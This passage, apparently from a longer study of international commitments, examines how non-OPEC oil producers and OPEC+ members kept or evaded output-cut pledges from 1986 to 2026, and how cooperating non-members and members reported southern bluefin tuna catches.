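| Mexico, 1998–99 | 100,000, later 200,000 | Exports of 1.84 million in early 1998 | April–December 1998, later extended | Joint deal with Saudi Arabia and Venezuela | Uncertain |
| Norway, 1998–2000 | 100,000, then 200,000 from April 1999 | Total output (first cut about 3%) | May–December 1998, extended to March 2000 | Could end early if prices did not respond | Uncertain |
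| Russia and Oman, 1998–99 | 100,000 and 50,000 | Unclear | From 1998, enlarged in 1999 | Alongside OPEC's cuts | Uncertain |
| Norway, 2002 | 150,000 | Projected output of 3.17 million | January–June | Others cut too and the market responds | 100% |
| Mexico, 2002 | 100,000 | Earlier output | From January | In return for OPEC's cut | 100% in January |
| Russia, 2002 | 150,000 | Exports, with a dispute over which ones | January–March, extended to June | In return for OPEC's cut | None; exports rose |
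| Oman and Angola, 2002 | 40,000 and 22,500 | Earlier output | From January | In return for OPEC's cut | None in January; Angola's output rose |
| Norway, 2020 | 250,000 in June, 134,000 in July–December | Reference output of 1.859 million | June–December | Large producers also cut | 126% in June, 90% in July |

Most of the promises made in 1986 had little visible effect. The Soviet Union said it would withhold about 100,000 barrels a day, and China about 77,000. But China also said it had already made a cut of the same size in the first half of the year, and the Los Angeles Times' *Norway Backs OPEC by Cutting Its Oil Exports* (1986) described it as unclear whether China's promise changed anything. Mexico, Egypt and Malaysia also offered restraint. Production outside OPEC still rose slightly, from an average of 37.2 million barrels a day in 1986 to 37.4 million in the first nine months of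 1987. Analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Boost in Non-OPEC Oil Output Is Offsetting Cartel's Cuts, Analysts Say* thought only Norway had a definite plan for cutting.

The effect of the 1998–99 promises is hard to separate from that of other causes. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie lowered its forecast of Norway's 1998 output from 3.44 to 3.29 million barrels a day after the government announced its cut. But the government had also postponed 12 field developments to cool an overheating economy, and several new fields had start-up problems. Oil & Gas Journal's *Norway's cutbacks only a minor obstacle* (1998) reports that Wood Mackenzie still expected Norway's output to rise sharply by the end of the year and to average 450,000 barrels a day more in 1999. The promised cut was 100,000 barrels a day, so even full compliance would only have slowed that growth.

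The evidence is better for January 2002, when the International Energy Agency (IEA), which represents oil-importing countries, found that Norway and Mexico had cut by the amounts they promised. Oman's output had not changed, and Angola's had risen by 70,000 barrels a day because a large new field had opened. The ten OPEC members with quotas did worse than Norway and Mexico, delivering 43% of their promised cut (640,000 of 1.5 million barrels a day). However, Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC and Russia increase oil output despite production cut pact* (2002) notes that Norway and Mexico had both raised production in December, probably to meet existing contracts. Measuring the January cut from December's output would therefore overstate it.

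### How Norway cut, and how much would have happened anyway

Norway's oil ministry issues each field a permit that sets how much it may produce, usually for a year at a time. The ministry can carry out a national cut by issuing permits for smaller amounts. Private companies are then legally required to produce less, even though Norway itself has only made a promise.

When Norway began to cooperate with OPEC in 1986, Brundtland said that output would not fall below the current 900,000 barrels a day but would rise more slowly than planned. The government first put 10% of exports into storage. A ministry spokesman admitted that this meant "very little or nothing to the market", although it might have a psychological effect. In February 1987, the government told companies to produce 7.5% less than their approved plans.

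This cut had a weak baseline. Kvadsheim explains in *Production restrictions*, a history published by the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, that the companies' own projections determined how much they had to cut. A company could gain by exaggerating what it would have produced, or by counting a technical problem as part of its cut. Suppose a company planned to produce 100,000 barrels a day from a field that could produce only 85,000. It would appear to have cut output by 15%, twice the required amount, while pumping as much as it could.

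Something like this happened at Gullfaks, a new North Sea field that was falling short of its forecasts. The nearby Statfjord field lies partly in British waters, and Britain would not let its companies there take part in a cut. The Norwegian companies at Statfjord therefore arranged for Gullfaks to make their cut as well as its own. A former Statfjord manager told the museum that Gullfaks had an "excess" of restrictions, which Statfjord could use. The arrangement let companies cut wherever it cost them least, but it also let them trade a production shortfall as if it were a cut.

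Kvadsheim thinks the restrictions probably lowered Norwegian production, but by less than the full 7.5%. He explains that the government had little reason to check, because a real cut reduced its tax revenue and barely affected the world price, while the appearance of a cut was enough to support OPEC politically. An outsider in this position gains most by making a promise that others believe and only partly keeping it.

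The 2002 cut was more convincing. Norway promised to produce 3.02 million barrels a day in the first half of the year instead of a projected 3.17 million, and its Petroleum Directorate later reported an average of exactly 3.02 million, according to MEES's *Norway Sets Out Future Oil And Gas Exploration And Production Policy* (2002). Statoil (2002), the Norwegian state oil company, reported that it had reduced output at five fields during March and shut a sixth for just over two days, so at least some of the cut was real. In early April, all its fields were producing normally again within the limits for the new quarter, which means the cut had stopped restricting them, at least for the moment. The true reduction over the six months may therefore have been less than 150,000 barrels a day.

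By 2020, the Norwegian government had a better way to set the baseline. The pandemic had sharply reduced demand for oil, and OPEC+ had agreed on large cuts from May, but Norway acted separately. According to the Ministry of Petroleum and Energy's *Reducing oil production on the Norwegian Continental Shelf* (2020), the baseline came mainly from permit applications and from figures that companies had reported for the national budget in autumn 2019, before they had any reason to inflate them for a cut. The ministry updated the estimates with information from early 2020 but did not contact the companies while setting the baseline.

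The reference level of 1.859 million barrels a day was still open to question, because Norway had produced only 1.68 million in March, according to Energy Voice. Measured from March, the June ceiling of 1.609 million was a cut of about 70,000 barrels a day, not 250,000, and the ceiling for the rest of the year allowed an increase of 45,000. But March is too low a baseline, because output would probably have risen without the cut. The large new Johan Sverdrup field was doing better than companies had forecast, and operators had postponed spring maintenance.

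Norway announced that its production in December 2020 would be 300,000 barrels a day less than the companies had planned. Of this, 166,000 came from new fields whose opening had been delayed until 2021, partly because of infection control measures. Only the other 134,000, or 45%, came from the new production limits.

Norway produced 1.543 million barrels a day in June, 66,000 below that month's ceiling, and 1.739 million in July, 14,000 above the July ceiling. The Ministry of Petroleum and Energy's *Norwegian oil production cuts in July* (2020) explains that fields could add their June shortfall to their limits for the second half of the year. Spread over those six months, the allowance came to about 11,000 barrels a day. Norway thus had a simple compensation rule, which outsiders usually lack, although here it let fields produce more later because they had cut too much.

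All of these cuts also cost the producers less than the revenue they gave up at the time, because oil left in the ground can be sold later. If Norway withheld 150,000 barrels a day at $20 a barrel, it gave up $3 million a day in immediate revenue but kept the oil. A producer that expects the price to rise may lose little by waiting.

### Russia's promise and its rising exports

Russia promised to reduce its exports by 150,000 barrels a day in the first quarter of 2002, and its energy minister said in early February that it had done so. Trade estimates did not show the promised fall, though they disagreed about how much exports had changed. The IEA found that exports had risen by about 500,000 barrels a day between December and January, according to Petroleum News' *Oil prices likely to drift until second half of the year* (2002). The newsletter *Petroleum Argus* put January's pipeline exports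 close to a post-Soviet record, although a New York Times report citing the same newsletter described total exports as unchanged.

Russian officials answered that the promise covered only exports by pipeline, which left companies free to send more oil by other routes. Figures from *Petroleum Argus* suggested that Russia had not kept even this narrower promise. It was also unclear whether the government felt bound by the promise. RFE/RL (2002) reported that Prime Minister Mikhail Kasyanov had told an audience in New York, "We have no agreement with OPEC."

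Russian companies had a strong reason to export. An unusually warm winter had left a surplus of oil at home, and domestic crude had fallen to about $4 a barrel while Brent was selling for more than $19, a difference of about $15 before transport costs and taxes. The promise also covered only crude oil, so companies could refine the surplus and export it as fuel.

Norway could write its cut into each field's permit, but much of Russia's oil came from private companies that were expanding quickly. One of them, Sibneft, planned to raise production in 2002 and saw no conflict with the government's promise, because it expected to sell the additional oil in Russia. The state company Transneft operated the export pipelines and could presumably have carried less oil, so Russia's failure probably reflects a lack of will as well as control.

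Russia would have given up little even if the government had enforced the promise. Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC's Russia gambit success ensures firm oil prices in 2002* (2002) argued that the size of the cut matched seasonal limits on transport, which would have held back exports anyway. But according to a Reuters report cited by RFE/RL (2002), exports in January to April were 25% higher, although Russia had promised a 5% cut.

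OPEC detected the breach within about six weeks but did not carry out its threat. In February, an OPEC source told a Russian news agency that good relations with Russia were too important for OPEC to push the country hard. In March, Russia formally extended the limit to the second quarter, and OPEC left its own production target unchanged. The Russian government ended the arrangement in June. In the earlier formula, p was low because OPEC was unwilling to respond, even though it could see the breach. Oil prices had also risen to more than $26 a barrel by June, which gave OPEC less reason to start a price war.

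Russia's reputation may have suffered slightly. When it joined a new round of cuts in December 2016, Hart Energy still recalled the country's failure to make the cuts it had promised 15 years earlier, but OPEC made the deal anyway.

### Why some promises held

Short terms made it easier for governments to promise cuts, but they do not explain which governments kept their word. Norway kept its six-month promise in 2002, while Russia's exports rose from the start of its first promise, which covered only three months. Norway extended its five-month cut of 1987 to more than three years and its eight-month cut of 1998 to almost two. These extensions fit the theory that a fixed end date does less harm when others expect renewal. Short terms also allowed Norway to reconsider each time, and it ended the 2002 cut on schedule once prices had recovered.

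Administrative control fits the results better. Norway could change its field permits, and Mexico's energy ministry could instruct Pemex to export less. But the Gullfaks case shows that a government with full legal control may still accept cuts that exist only on paper if it has no interest in checking them. The comparison also rests on very few countries, and Norway and Mexico may have differed from Russia in other ways, such as how much they valued good relations with OPEC.

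Public statistics made promises easier to check. Lajous writes that Mexico published detailed figures less than 30 days after the end of each month, while OPEC members kept theirs secret, and he argues that this openness made Mexico's commitments more credible. Anyone could see from Norway's monthly figures that its production in July 2020 had exceeded the ceiling. But OPEC could see Russia's breach without reliable official figures, and still did not punish it. Even accurate monthly figures for Gullfaks would have shown only how much oil it pumped in 1987, not how much of the gap between planned and actual output was a deliberate cut.

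## OPEC+ since 2016: pledges measured by outside estimates

In December 2016, eleven producers outside OPEC voluntarily promised to cut output alongside it. Their promise came with regular monitoring by a joint committee and, from 2020, a procedure for making up missed cuts, both of which outsiders' promises usually lack. Russia and Oman have since stayed fairly close to their targets or returned to them. Kazakhstan has repeatedly exceeded its target while promising to make up for the excess later.

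### Cutting output by "managed decline"

The text of the agreement, OPEC's *Declaration of Cooperation* (2017), names Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Brunei, Equatorial Guinea, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Mexico, Oman, Russia, Sudan and South Sudan. They promised to cut their combined output by 558,000 barrels a day for six months from January 2017, on top of OPEC's own cut of 1.2 million. They could do this "voluntarily or through managed decline". Equatorial Guinea joined OPEC soon afterwards, while the other ten stayed outside.

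The words "managed decline" allowed a country to count a fall in output that would happen anyway. Mexico promised to cut 100,000 barrels a day and said it would do so through managed decline. Pemex already expected the country's output to fall by 185,000 barrels a day in 2017, as Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC, non-OPEC producers reach oil-production curtailment deal* (2016) reports. Mexico could therefore have produced 85,000 barrels a day more than it planned and still claimed full compliance.

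Kazakhstan promised a cut of 20,000 barrels a day just as a huge new field, Kashagan, was starting up. Its energy minister said the country would not limit output at Kashagan or its two other largest fields, which together produced almost 60% of its oil. The IEA left its forecast for Kazakhstan largely unchanged and expected output to rise by 160,000 barrels a day in 2017. Mexico and Kazakhstan accounted for more than a fifth of the 558,000 barrels a day pledged, and neither had to give up much to make its promise.

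Russia promised the largest cut, 300,000 barrels a day from its October 2016 output of about 11.2 million, the highest it had reached. In January and February 2017, its output was only 120,000 barrels a day below that level, a compliance rate of 40%. But an executive of the state-controlled oil company Rosneft claimed a rate of 137% for the first quarter, according to Argus Media's *Rosneft moves the goalposts on compliance*. He was comparing Russia's output with a gradual schedule that Russia had announced for itself, although the agreement required the cut from January.

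Measured compliance can depend heavily on whether a cut is compared with the phased schedule or the full pledge. Russia's energy minister had said that output would be 200,000 barrels a day lower by the end of March. If the cut grew evenly from zero, it would average 100,000 barrels a day over the quarter. An average cut of 137,000 would then be 137% compliance with that schedule, but only 46% compliance with the promised 300,000.

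The eleven non-members together delivered less than half of their promised cut in the first two months, while OPEC delivered 115% of its own in January and 103% in February. The Saudi oil minister, Khalid al-Falih, warned that his country would not "carry the burden of free riders". In May 2017 OPEC nevertheless extended the arrangement for nine months, and it later extended it through 2018. Russia said it had reached its full cut by about the start of May.

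### The price war of 2020

Cooperation broke down in March 2020, when the pandemic was reducing demand for oil. OPEC proposed cutting another 1.5 million barrels a day, with non-members contributing a third. Russia refused, and the existing cuts were due to expire at the end of the month. Saudi Arabia quickly lowered its selling prices and announced it would supply more than 12 million barrels a day in April. Brent crude fell by about a quarter when trading resumed after the weekend.

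OPEC had not punished Russia for breaking its promise in 2002, but this time Saudi Arabia started a price war, which lasted about a month. Russia had refused openly, so Saudi Arabia did not have to infer a breach from falling prices, as the firms in Green and Porter's model must. The price war's effect on Russia is hard to separate from that of the pandemic, which would have brought prices down anyway.

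In April, OPEC+ agreed to cut 9.7 million barrels a day in May and June, and smaller amounts until April 2022. Most countries were supposed to cut by 23% from an agreed baseline. Mexico's share would have been 400,000 barrels a day, but its government was trying to revive Pemex and would cut only 100,000. The others accepted this after several days of argument. Mexico had a strong position because the others were unlikely to abandon a cut of almost 10 million barrels a day over a shortfall of 300,000.

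President Donald Trump offered to make up much of the shortfall with cuts in the United States, but his offer was in effect another managed decline. American companies were already reducing output because prices and demand had collapsed, and Argus Media notes that they would have done so without prodding from Trump.

American companies also risked breaking the law if they coordinated their own cuts. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission accused Scott Sheffield, the former chief executive of the oil company Pioneer, of coordinating output reductions with rivals and OPEC. It proposed an order barring him from ExxonMobil's board. Pioneer replied that the commission had misread the nature and intent of his actions.

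### How OPEC+ estimates what a country produces

Countries send their own production figures to OPEC, but OPEC+ judges compliance by the average estimate of several outside agencies and consultancies, known as secondary sources. A technical committee reports on the results each month. The Joint Ministerial Monitoring Committee reviews compliance and may recommend action or call a meeting of the whole group. The ministerial committee now meets every two months, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ delays output decision amid shipping cost concerns* (2026).

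The committee cannot fine a country or force it to cut output, and some of the countries it monitors are also members. Kommersant's *Семерка ОПЕК+ прекращает ежемесячное утверждение квот на добычу нефти* (2026) lists eight members, including Iraq and Kazakhstan, which have overproduced the most in recent years.

Small errors in the estimates can determine whether a country appears to meet its quota. S&P Global's *Iraq, Russia and Kazakhstan submit OPEC+ compensation plans* (2024) reports that one of the secondary sources put Russia's June 2024 output at 9.10 million barrels a day, against a quota of 8.978 million. That is 1.4% over, so a slightly lower estimate would have shown Russia within its quota. The same survey put Iraq 5.5% over and Kazakhstan 4.9% over, so their apparent breaches were less likely to be the result of estimation error.

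OPEC+ also chooses the agencies that estimate its members' output. In 2022, it dropped the IEA and added the consultancies Wood Mackenzie and Rystad Energy. In 2025, it dropped Rystad and the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) and added Kpler, OilX and ESAI. Such changes can move the average of the agencies' estimates even if output stays the same. Suppose two of seven agencies put a country's output 100,000 barrels a day higher than the other five do. Replacing those two with agencies that agree with the other five lowers the average by about 29,000 barrels a day.

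Russia restricted its oil statistics after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 and stopped publishing production figures in 2023, which made its output harder to check. The secondary sources then had to rely more on evidence from ports, pipelines and refineries. S&P Global reports that officials from Iraq, Russia and Kazakhstan also argued their case directly to the secondary sources in the weeks before July 2024, when OPEC published the three countries' plans to make up for overproduction.

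Tankers provide some of the best evidence. Most ships broadcast their position by radio, and analysts can estimate a ship's cargo from its size and how low it sits in the water. Satellites can photograph ships that have switched off their transmitters. Satellite images can also help measure oil in storage, because many tanks have floating roofs whose shadows change with the oil level. Analysts then estimate production by adding exports, the crude that refineries and power stations use, and any increase in storage.

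Iraq shows the limits of this method. In spring 2024, it capped exports at 3.3 million barrels a day and planned to refine 400,000 to 500,000 and burn up to 75,000 for power, according to reports in Argus Media. If exports and power use both reached their limits and stocks did not change, Iraq would produce 3.78 to 3.88 million barrels a day, below its quota of 4 million.

But these figures leave out most of the oil from the semi-autonomous Kurdistan region, which went to local refineries or the black market because an export pipeline had closed. The federal oil ministry put Kurdish production at no more than 50,000 barrels a day, while S&P Global estimated about 250,000. Iraq stays below its quota if the ministry's figure is added, but exceeds it if S&P Global's is used instead. Tracking tankers cannot settle whether Iraq kept to its quota, because much of the disputed oil is never shipped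 by tanker.

### Promising to cut later

Since 2020, an OPEC+ country that exceeds its target has been able to submit a compensation plan, promising to produce less than its target in later months. Unlike the citric acid producers described earlier, the country does not have to buy anything from the other countries. It keeps the money from its extra sales and owes a future cut, without interest. If the oil price stays the same and interest rates are 5%, delaying the cut by two years reduces its cost by about 9%.

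In July 2024, OPEC published plans by Iraq, Kazakhstan and Russia to compensate for 2.284 million barrels a day of overproduction. OPEC calculated that figure by adding the average daily overproduction for each of the six months from January to June, so the three countries' combined overproduction averaged about 380,000 barrels a day.

Some of the promised compensation would probably have happened anyway because of planned maintenance. Kazakhstan said in May 2024 that it had timed its cuts to coincide with maintenance at Kashagan and Tengiz, two of its largest fields. In its July plan, it scheduled 265,000 of its 620,000 in compensation for October alone.

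By September 2025, the total had doubled to 4.779 million. Argus Media's *Opec+ overproducers update compensation plans* (2025) explains that this equalled an average of 252,000 barrels a day over the 19 months since January 2024, or roughly 145 million barrels in all. Kazakhstan owed more than half of it.

The table gives the outstanding amounts in thousands of barrels a day, added up across months. A dash marks a country with no listed amount. The September 2025 figures come from Interfax's *OPEC+ 'volunteers' must compensate 4.8 mln bpd of overproduction by July 2026* (2025). The January 2026 figures are sums of the monthly cuts in Rigzone's *OPEC Receives Updated Compensation Plans from 4 Countries* (2026), and the February figures come from Shafaq News' *OPEC* (2026).

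| Country | July 2024 | September 2025 | January 2026 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq (OPEC) | 1,184 | 1,400 | 771 | 614 |
| United Arab Emirates (OPEC until May 2026) | – | 309 | 223 | 193 |
| Kuwait (OPEC) | – | 59 | – | – |
| Kazakhstan | 620 | 2,630 | 3,536 | 3,488 |
| Russia | 480 | 311 | – | – |
| Oman | – | 70 | 40 | 38 |
| Total | 2,284 | 4,779 | 4,570 | 4,333 |

Between September 2025 and January 2026, the three OPEC members in the table reduced what they owed by 44%, while the total for the three non-members rose by 19%. Kazakhstan accounted for all of that rise, since Russia no longer appeared on the list and the small amount Oman owed had fallen by almost half. On this evidence, OPEC membership matters less than which country is making the promise.

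The quotas in force in September 2026, after the additional voluntary cuts had ended, give a rough baseline for measuring the cuts in June 2024. Against that baseline, Russia had promised to cut 971,000 barrels a day and delivered 87% of that amount. Kazakhstan delivered 55% of its promised 160,000, and Iraq, an OPEC member, delivered 49% of its 431,000. These rates assume that each country could have produced its full September 2026 quota in June 2024, which may be too generous.

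### Did countries repay what they owed?

A country's debt could fall without any cut in output, because OPEC+ was raising quotas at the same time. Russia produced 9.10 million barrels a day in June 2024, 122,000 over its quota. By February 2026 the quota had risen to 9.574 million, so the same output would have counted as 474,000 barrels a day of compensation. In 2024, an analyst quoted by S&P Global pointed out that higher quotas would help the three countries meet their plans.

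Kazakhstan scheduled 97% of the compensation cuts it owed for earlier overproduction, as of September 2025, for the first half of 2026. It was to produce only 10,000 to 35,000 barrels a day below its target until the end of 2025, then increase the cut to 650,000 barrels a day by June 2026, about 40% of its quota. In October 2025, its energy minister said the country could not yet fully meet its schedule, according to OilReview's *OPEC+ посилює компенсаційні скорочення* (2026).

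The reason was a large expansion of the Tengiz field, where a group led by the American company Chevron had started new production in January 2025. A government that holds back such a project loses revenue and may damage its relations with foreign investors. Kazakhstan also defended its output in the winter of 2024 by saying that much of its natural gas comes out of the ground with its oil, so cutting oil would have left it short of gas when demand was high.

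Kazakhstan's debt did fall slightly in December 2025, but by accident. Drone attacks damaged a mooring at the Black Sea terminal through which it exports most of its oil, and bad weather caused further delays. Output dropped to 1.522 million barrels a day, 47,000 below the target of 1.569 million. The next schedule reduced Kazakhstan's debt by 48,000, so the disruption counted almost exactly as much as a deliberate cut of the same size would have.

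In that month, Iraq's debt fell by 157,000 barrels a day, compared with a planned 120,000, and the UAE's fell by 30,000, compared with a planned 10,000. Kazakhstan had planned to repay 131,000. The total kept falling, to 3.944 million in TASS's *OPEC+ countries to compensate 3.944 mln bpd of overproduced oil by July* (2026) and 3.797 million in the following schedule. Disruption in Kazakhstan probably explains much of this decline, because its output averaged only 1.39 million barrels a day in the first quarter of 2026.

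The second quarter was a clearer test. According to Fakti.bg's *OPEC+ countries will compensate for 3.797 million barrels per day* (2026), Kazakhstan planned to produce between 619,000 and 879,000 barrels a day below its target each month from March to June, which meant producing no more than about 1 million barrels a day. Trend's *Kazakhstan's crude oil output falls 4.9% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026) cites an EIA estimate that it produced 1.85 million in the second quarter. By that estimate, Kazakhstan did not make the compensation cuts and exceeded its ordinary target by more than 200,000 barrels a day.

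The others did not respond with another price war. At their June meeting, they again stressed the "critical importance" of the compensation mechanism, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *41st OPEC and non-OPEC Ministerial Meeting* (2026). As with Russia in 2002, the breach was easy to see but had little consequence.

### The export disruption of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the war slowed tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. Al Bayan's *خلافات الطاقة الإنتاجية تعود إلى أوبك+.. العراق وكازاخستان تطالبان برفع حصصهما* (2026) reports that OPEC+ members in the Middle East produced less than their quotas for most of the year because they could not export normally. The EIA expected crude output from OPEC+ countries to average 30.08 million barrels a day in 2026, down from 33.33 million in 2025.

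The countries had little choice about this drop in output, which looks on paper like an extraordinary cut of more than 3 million barrels a day. Most of them would have gained by selling more. The Associated Press reported in *Major OPEC+ members end meeting without disclosing 2027 production targets* (2026) that oil prices ranged from $72 to $114 a barrel after the war began.

Kazakhstan's output also fell for reasons other than restraint. Qazinform's *KazMunayGas boosts oil transportation despite lower production in 9 months of 2026* (2026) attributes much of the decline at the national oil company to an incident at Tengiz in January and limits on deliveries to the export pipeline. In June, a Ukrainian strike on a Russian gas plant reduced output at Karachaganak, another large field, which then closed for maintenance for most of September. The country's total output was 8.3% lower in January–September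 2026 than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Kazakhstan's oil output rises in October after Karachaganak field overhaul* (2026).

One way to distinguish deliberate restraint from disruption is to look at output after the disruption eases. In October, after the maintenance had ended, Kazakhstan produced 1.76 million barrels a day, according to an IEA estimate in UA.News' *Kazakhstan asks OPEC+ to raise oil capacity assessment* (2026). That was about 8% above its October quota of 1.628 million. If Kazakhstan had been deliberately holding back earlier in the year, it might have stayed below its quota once it could export more.

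The countries making the additional voluntary cuts also raised their quotas during 2026. They had cut output by 1.65 million barrels a day in April 2023 and agreed to cut another 2.2 million that November. They reversed the later cut by September 2025 and 411,000 barrels a day of the earlier one by the end of that year. They then paused before resuming the increases. *OPEC+ to Increase Output by 188,000 bpd in September* (Lee, 2026) reports the last of these increases.

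Between March and September 2026, the combined quotas of the seven remaining countries rose by 1.13 million barrels a day. This is about what was left of the April 2023 cut, excluding the UAE's share, so that cut had in effect ended. But exports were still disrupted, so higher quotas did not mean that all the oil reached the market.

### The UAE's exit and the capacity audit

The UAE left OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May 2026. It had invested in new capacity and wanted a higher quota. It had mostly kept to the agreement, as its debt in February was 193,000 compared with Kazakhstan's 3.488 million. A country that takes its quota seriously may have more reason to leave than one that ignores it, because the quota limits its output. Compliance rates do not capture this kind of failure, since a country that leaves no longer has a target.

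OPEC+ had already tried to settle the dispute over quotas by measuring how much each country could produce. In November 2025, it agreed to an outside assessment of each country's maximum sustainable capacity. Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) gives the definition as the average crude output a country could reach within 90 days and sustain for a year, after allowing for planned maintenance. These figures would be the baselines for quotas from 2027, and countries could ask for a new assessment each year.

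The American consultancy DeGolyer and MacNaughton assessed most of the countries, but not Russia, Venezuela or Iran, which were under US sanctions. OPEC+ planned to have a non-American firm assess Russia and Venezuela, and to derive Iran's baseline from its average production in August–October 2026. Iran's baseline would then have reflected its wartime output rather than its capacity. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«أوبك بلس» يعتمد نتائج مراجعة القدرات الإنتاجية مرجعاً لخطوط الأساس في 2027* (2026) reports that the assessment relied on Iran's own data in the end.

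A capacity audit solves part of the baseline problem. A country can no longer choose a record month as its starting point, as Russia did in 2016. Nor can it count the natural decline of its fields as a cut once a new assessment accounts for that decline. But each country has a reason to exaggerate its capacity, as Norwegian companies did when they reported their own production plans in the 1980s. The consultants also need data from the countries they are assessing. According to The Straits Times' *OPEC+ delays oil capacity review after Iran war disrupts expansion plans* (2026), some countries had not supplied it by October 2026, and the war had made future capacity harder to estimate.

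The consultants' preliminary assessment put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, but Iraq wanted a figure of about 6 million. Its quota was 4.431 million, which required it to hold back about 10% of its capacity by the consultants' figure and 26% by its own. With the higher figure, Iraq would appear to be holding back more than three times as many barrels without changing its output. The IEA's capacity estimate of 4.87 million suggests that the lower figure is closer to the truth.

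The dispute was still unresolved when ministers met on 29 November 2026. They endorsed the assessments as a reference for the 2027 baselines, but allowed countries that disagreed to continue talks with the consultants until the end of March. They postponed the decision on new output levels until 6 June 2027, or earlier if market conditions permit. Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026) report in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* that Iraq had held up the review and warned that it might leave unless it received a higher quota. Kazakhstan also thought its assessment was too low.

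Delegates said that existing quotas would continue through the first quarter, although the official statement did not list any for 2027. The seven countries also stopped their separate monthly meetings to set quotas. Business Standard's *Opec+ to keep oil production quotas unchanged in early 2027, say delegates* (2026) reports that the freeze was unlikely to affect supply much, because most members were already pumping as much as they could. It also forecasts an oil surplus in 2027. If exports recover and prices fall, quotas will again require countries to give up sales, and their promises will be much more informative than in 2026.

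### Did OPEC and its allies reduce output?

In *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), written before OPEC's alliance with Russia, the political scientist Jeff Colgan found that OPEC had rarely constrained how much its members produced. As a group, they exceeded their quotas 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009, and countries did not produce noticeably less after joining. This supports the view of Downs and colleagues that states tend to make agreements that require little of them.

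*Oil Market Stabilization*, by Hossa Almutairi, Axel Pierru and James Smith, is more favourable to OPEC+. They modelled how the group adjusts output to offset unexpected changes in supply and demand, and estimated that it had reduced oil price volatility by up to half. They concluded that the allies had added to what OPEC could achieve alone. Independent confirmation would be useful because the estimate depends on assumptions about how prices would have moved without the group, and because Almutairi and Pierru worked at a research centre founded by the Saudi government.

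The two studies disagree less than they seem to. OPEC+ could steady prices by producing less in a slump and more in a boom, without reducing its average output over several years. A few large producers could also make most of these changes while the others ignored their quotas. Colgan's test would then show little restraint among the members, even though the group had affected the market.

Russia was the ally best placed to add to OPEC's influence. In June 2024, it was producing 849,000 barrels a day less than the quota it would have once the voluntary cuts ended, while Kazakhstan was producing 88,000 less than its own. But Western sanctions were also making Russian oil harder to sell. If Russia could not have exported much more, part of its apparent cut was involuntary, like the Gulf producers' losses in 2026.

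## Southern bluefin tuna: catch limits for non-members and the catch nobody recorded

Fishing catches are harder to observe than oil exports, which analysts can estimate by tracking tankers, because nobody can tell from outside what a fishing vessel has in its freezer. Southern bluefin tuna is a valuable fish that migrates through the southern oceans, and people in Japan eat most of the world's catch as sashimi. The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) sets a total allowable catch and divides it among its members. It has also given limits to non-members that promised to respect them, and they reported catches close to those limits. But a 2006 investigation found that vessels had probably caught more than 100,000 tonnes beyond the agreed limits, and suspicion fell mainly on Japan, a founding member.

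Australia, Japan and New Zealand introduced the first national limits in 1985, informally and voluntarily, and cut them by about half for the 1989 fishing year, according to *Considerations of the Implications of Large Unreported Catches of Southern Bluefin Tuna* (Polacheck and Davies, 2008). The three countries established the CCSBT in 1993. When the CCSBT could not agree on a total catch limit in 1998–2003 and again in 2007, they voluntarily kept to their earlier limits, except that Japan raised its catch in 1998 and 1999 for what it called an experimental fishing programme.

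### Cooperating non-members

A Cooperating Non-Member accepts a catch limit and reporting duties without joining the CCSBT. The CCSBT reviews its conduct every year before renewing the status. CCSBT's *Cooperating Non-members* (2015) lists three: the Philippines, South Africa and the European Union. They had to register their vessels, report their catch every month and supply trade documents with their fish. In return, they received a recognised share of the catch and could sell it in members' markets, especially Japan.

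The arrangement started badly. The CCSBT gave the Philippines a limit of 50 tonnes for 2005 but had received no catch reports by that year's review. South Africa "reluctantly" accepted 30 tonnes for vessels targeting the fish, proposed no limit for accidental catch, and did not answer requests for data.

Reporting later improved. The table shows what the two countries told the CCSBT they had caught, in tonnes.

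| | Limit | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 45 | 45.9 | 44.7 | 46.6 |
| South Africa | 40 | 41.4 | 45.5 | 32.0 |

Over the three years, the Philippines exceeded its combined limit by 1.6%, while South Africa stayed just under its own despite exceeding its 2008 limit by 14%. But the countries reported these figures themselves, and other records were incomplete. According to CCSBT's *Cooperating Non-members* (2010), the Philippines had not been stating in its requests for observers when its vessels were going to transfer southern bluefin to other ships.

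South Africa and the EU have since become members. The EU belongs to an "Extended Commission" because the CCSBT's founding convention does not let regional organisations join the commission itself, according to *Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna*, a page by Portugal's fisheries directorate (DGRM). By 2018, South Africa had a limit of 450 tonnes, including 27 tonnes voluntarily transferred from Japan. That was more than 11 times its limit as an outsider. The EU had only 11 tonnes, but it bans its longliners from targeting the species, so it gives up little by accepting a low limit.

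The Philippines did not join. By 2025, the CCSBT was inviting it to meetings as an observer, alongside countries such as China and Canada that have no catch limit. Nobody seems to hold a limit as a cooperating non-member any more. The CCSBT's published limits for 2024–2026 divide all but 6 tonnes of the allowable catch among members, with the rest set aside for research. South Africa's much larger quota suggests why an outsider with a serious interest in the fish would prefer to join.

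### Why nobody can count the catch at sea

Most vessels that fish for southern bluefin on the high seas are longliners, which trail lines carrying thousands of baited hooks. They may stay at sea for months, and their owners can keep the frozen fish for several years before selling it. The crew records the catch in a logbook, usually with no independent observer on board. Refrigerated carrier ships can collect the fish at sea (transhipment), so inspectors in port may never see the vessel that caught it.

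A crew can also record the wrong species. Polacheck and Davies note that southern bluefin is hard to tell from bigeye, a cheaper tuna, once the crew has removed the gills and guts and frozen the fish. A logbook showing the correct total weight could therefore conceal a large catch of southern bluefin.

In December 1996, a surveillance flight found at least 50 longliners in a prime fishing area that the Japanese government had closed. Forty were Japanese and several were from South Korea, which was not yet a member of the CCSBT. The flight covered a small area on one day, so it showed that illegal fishing was happening but not how much. Japan tightened some of its rules, but the CCSBT did not set up an independent check on catches.

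### Counting the fish in the market

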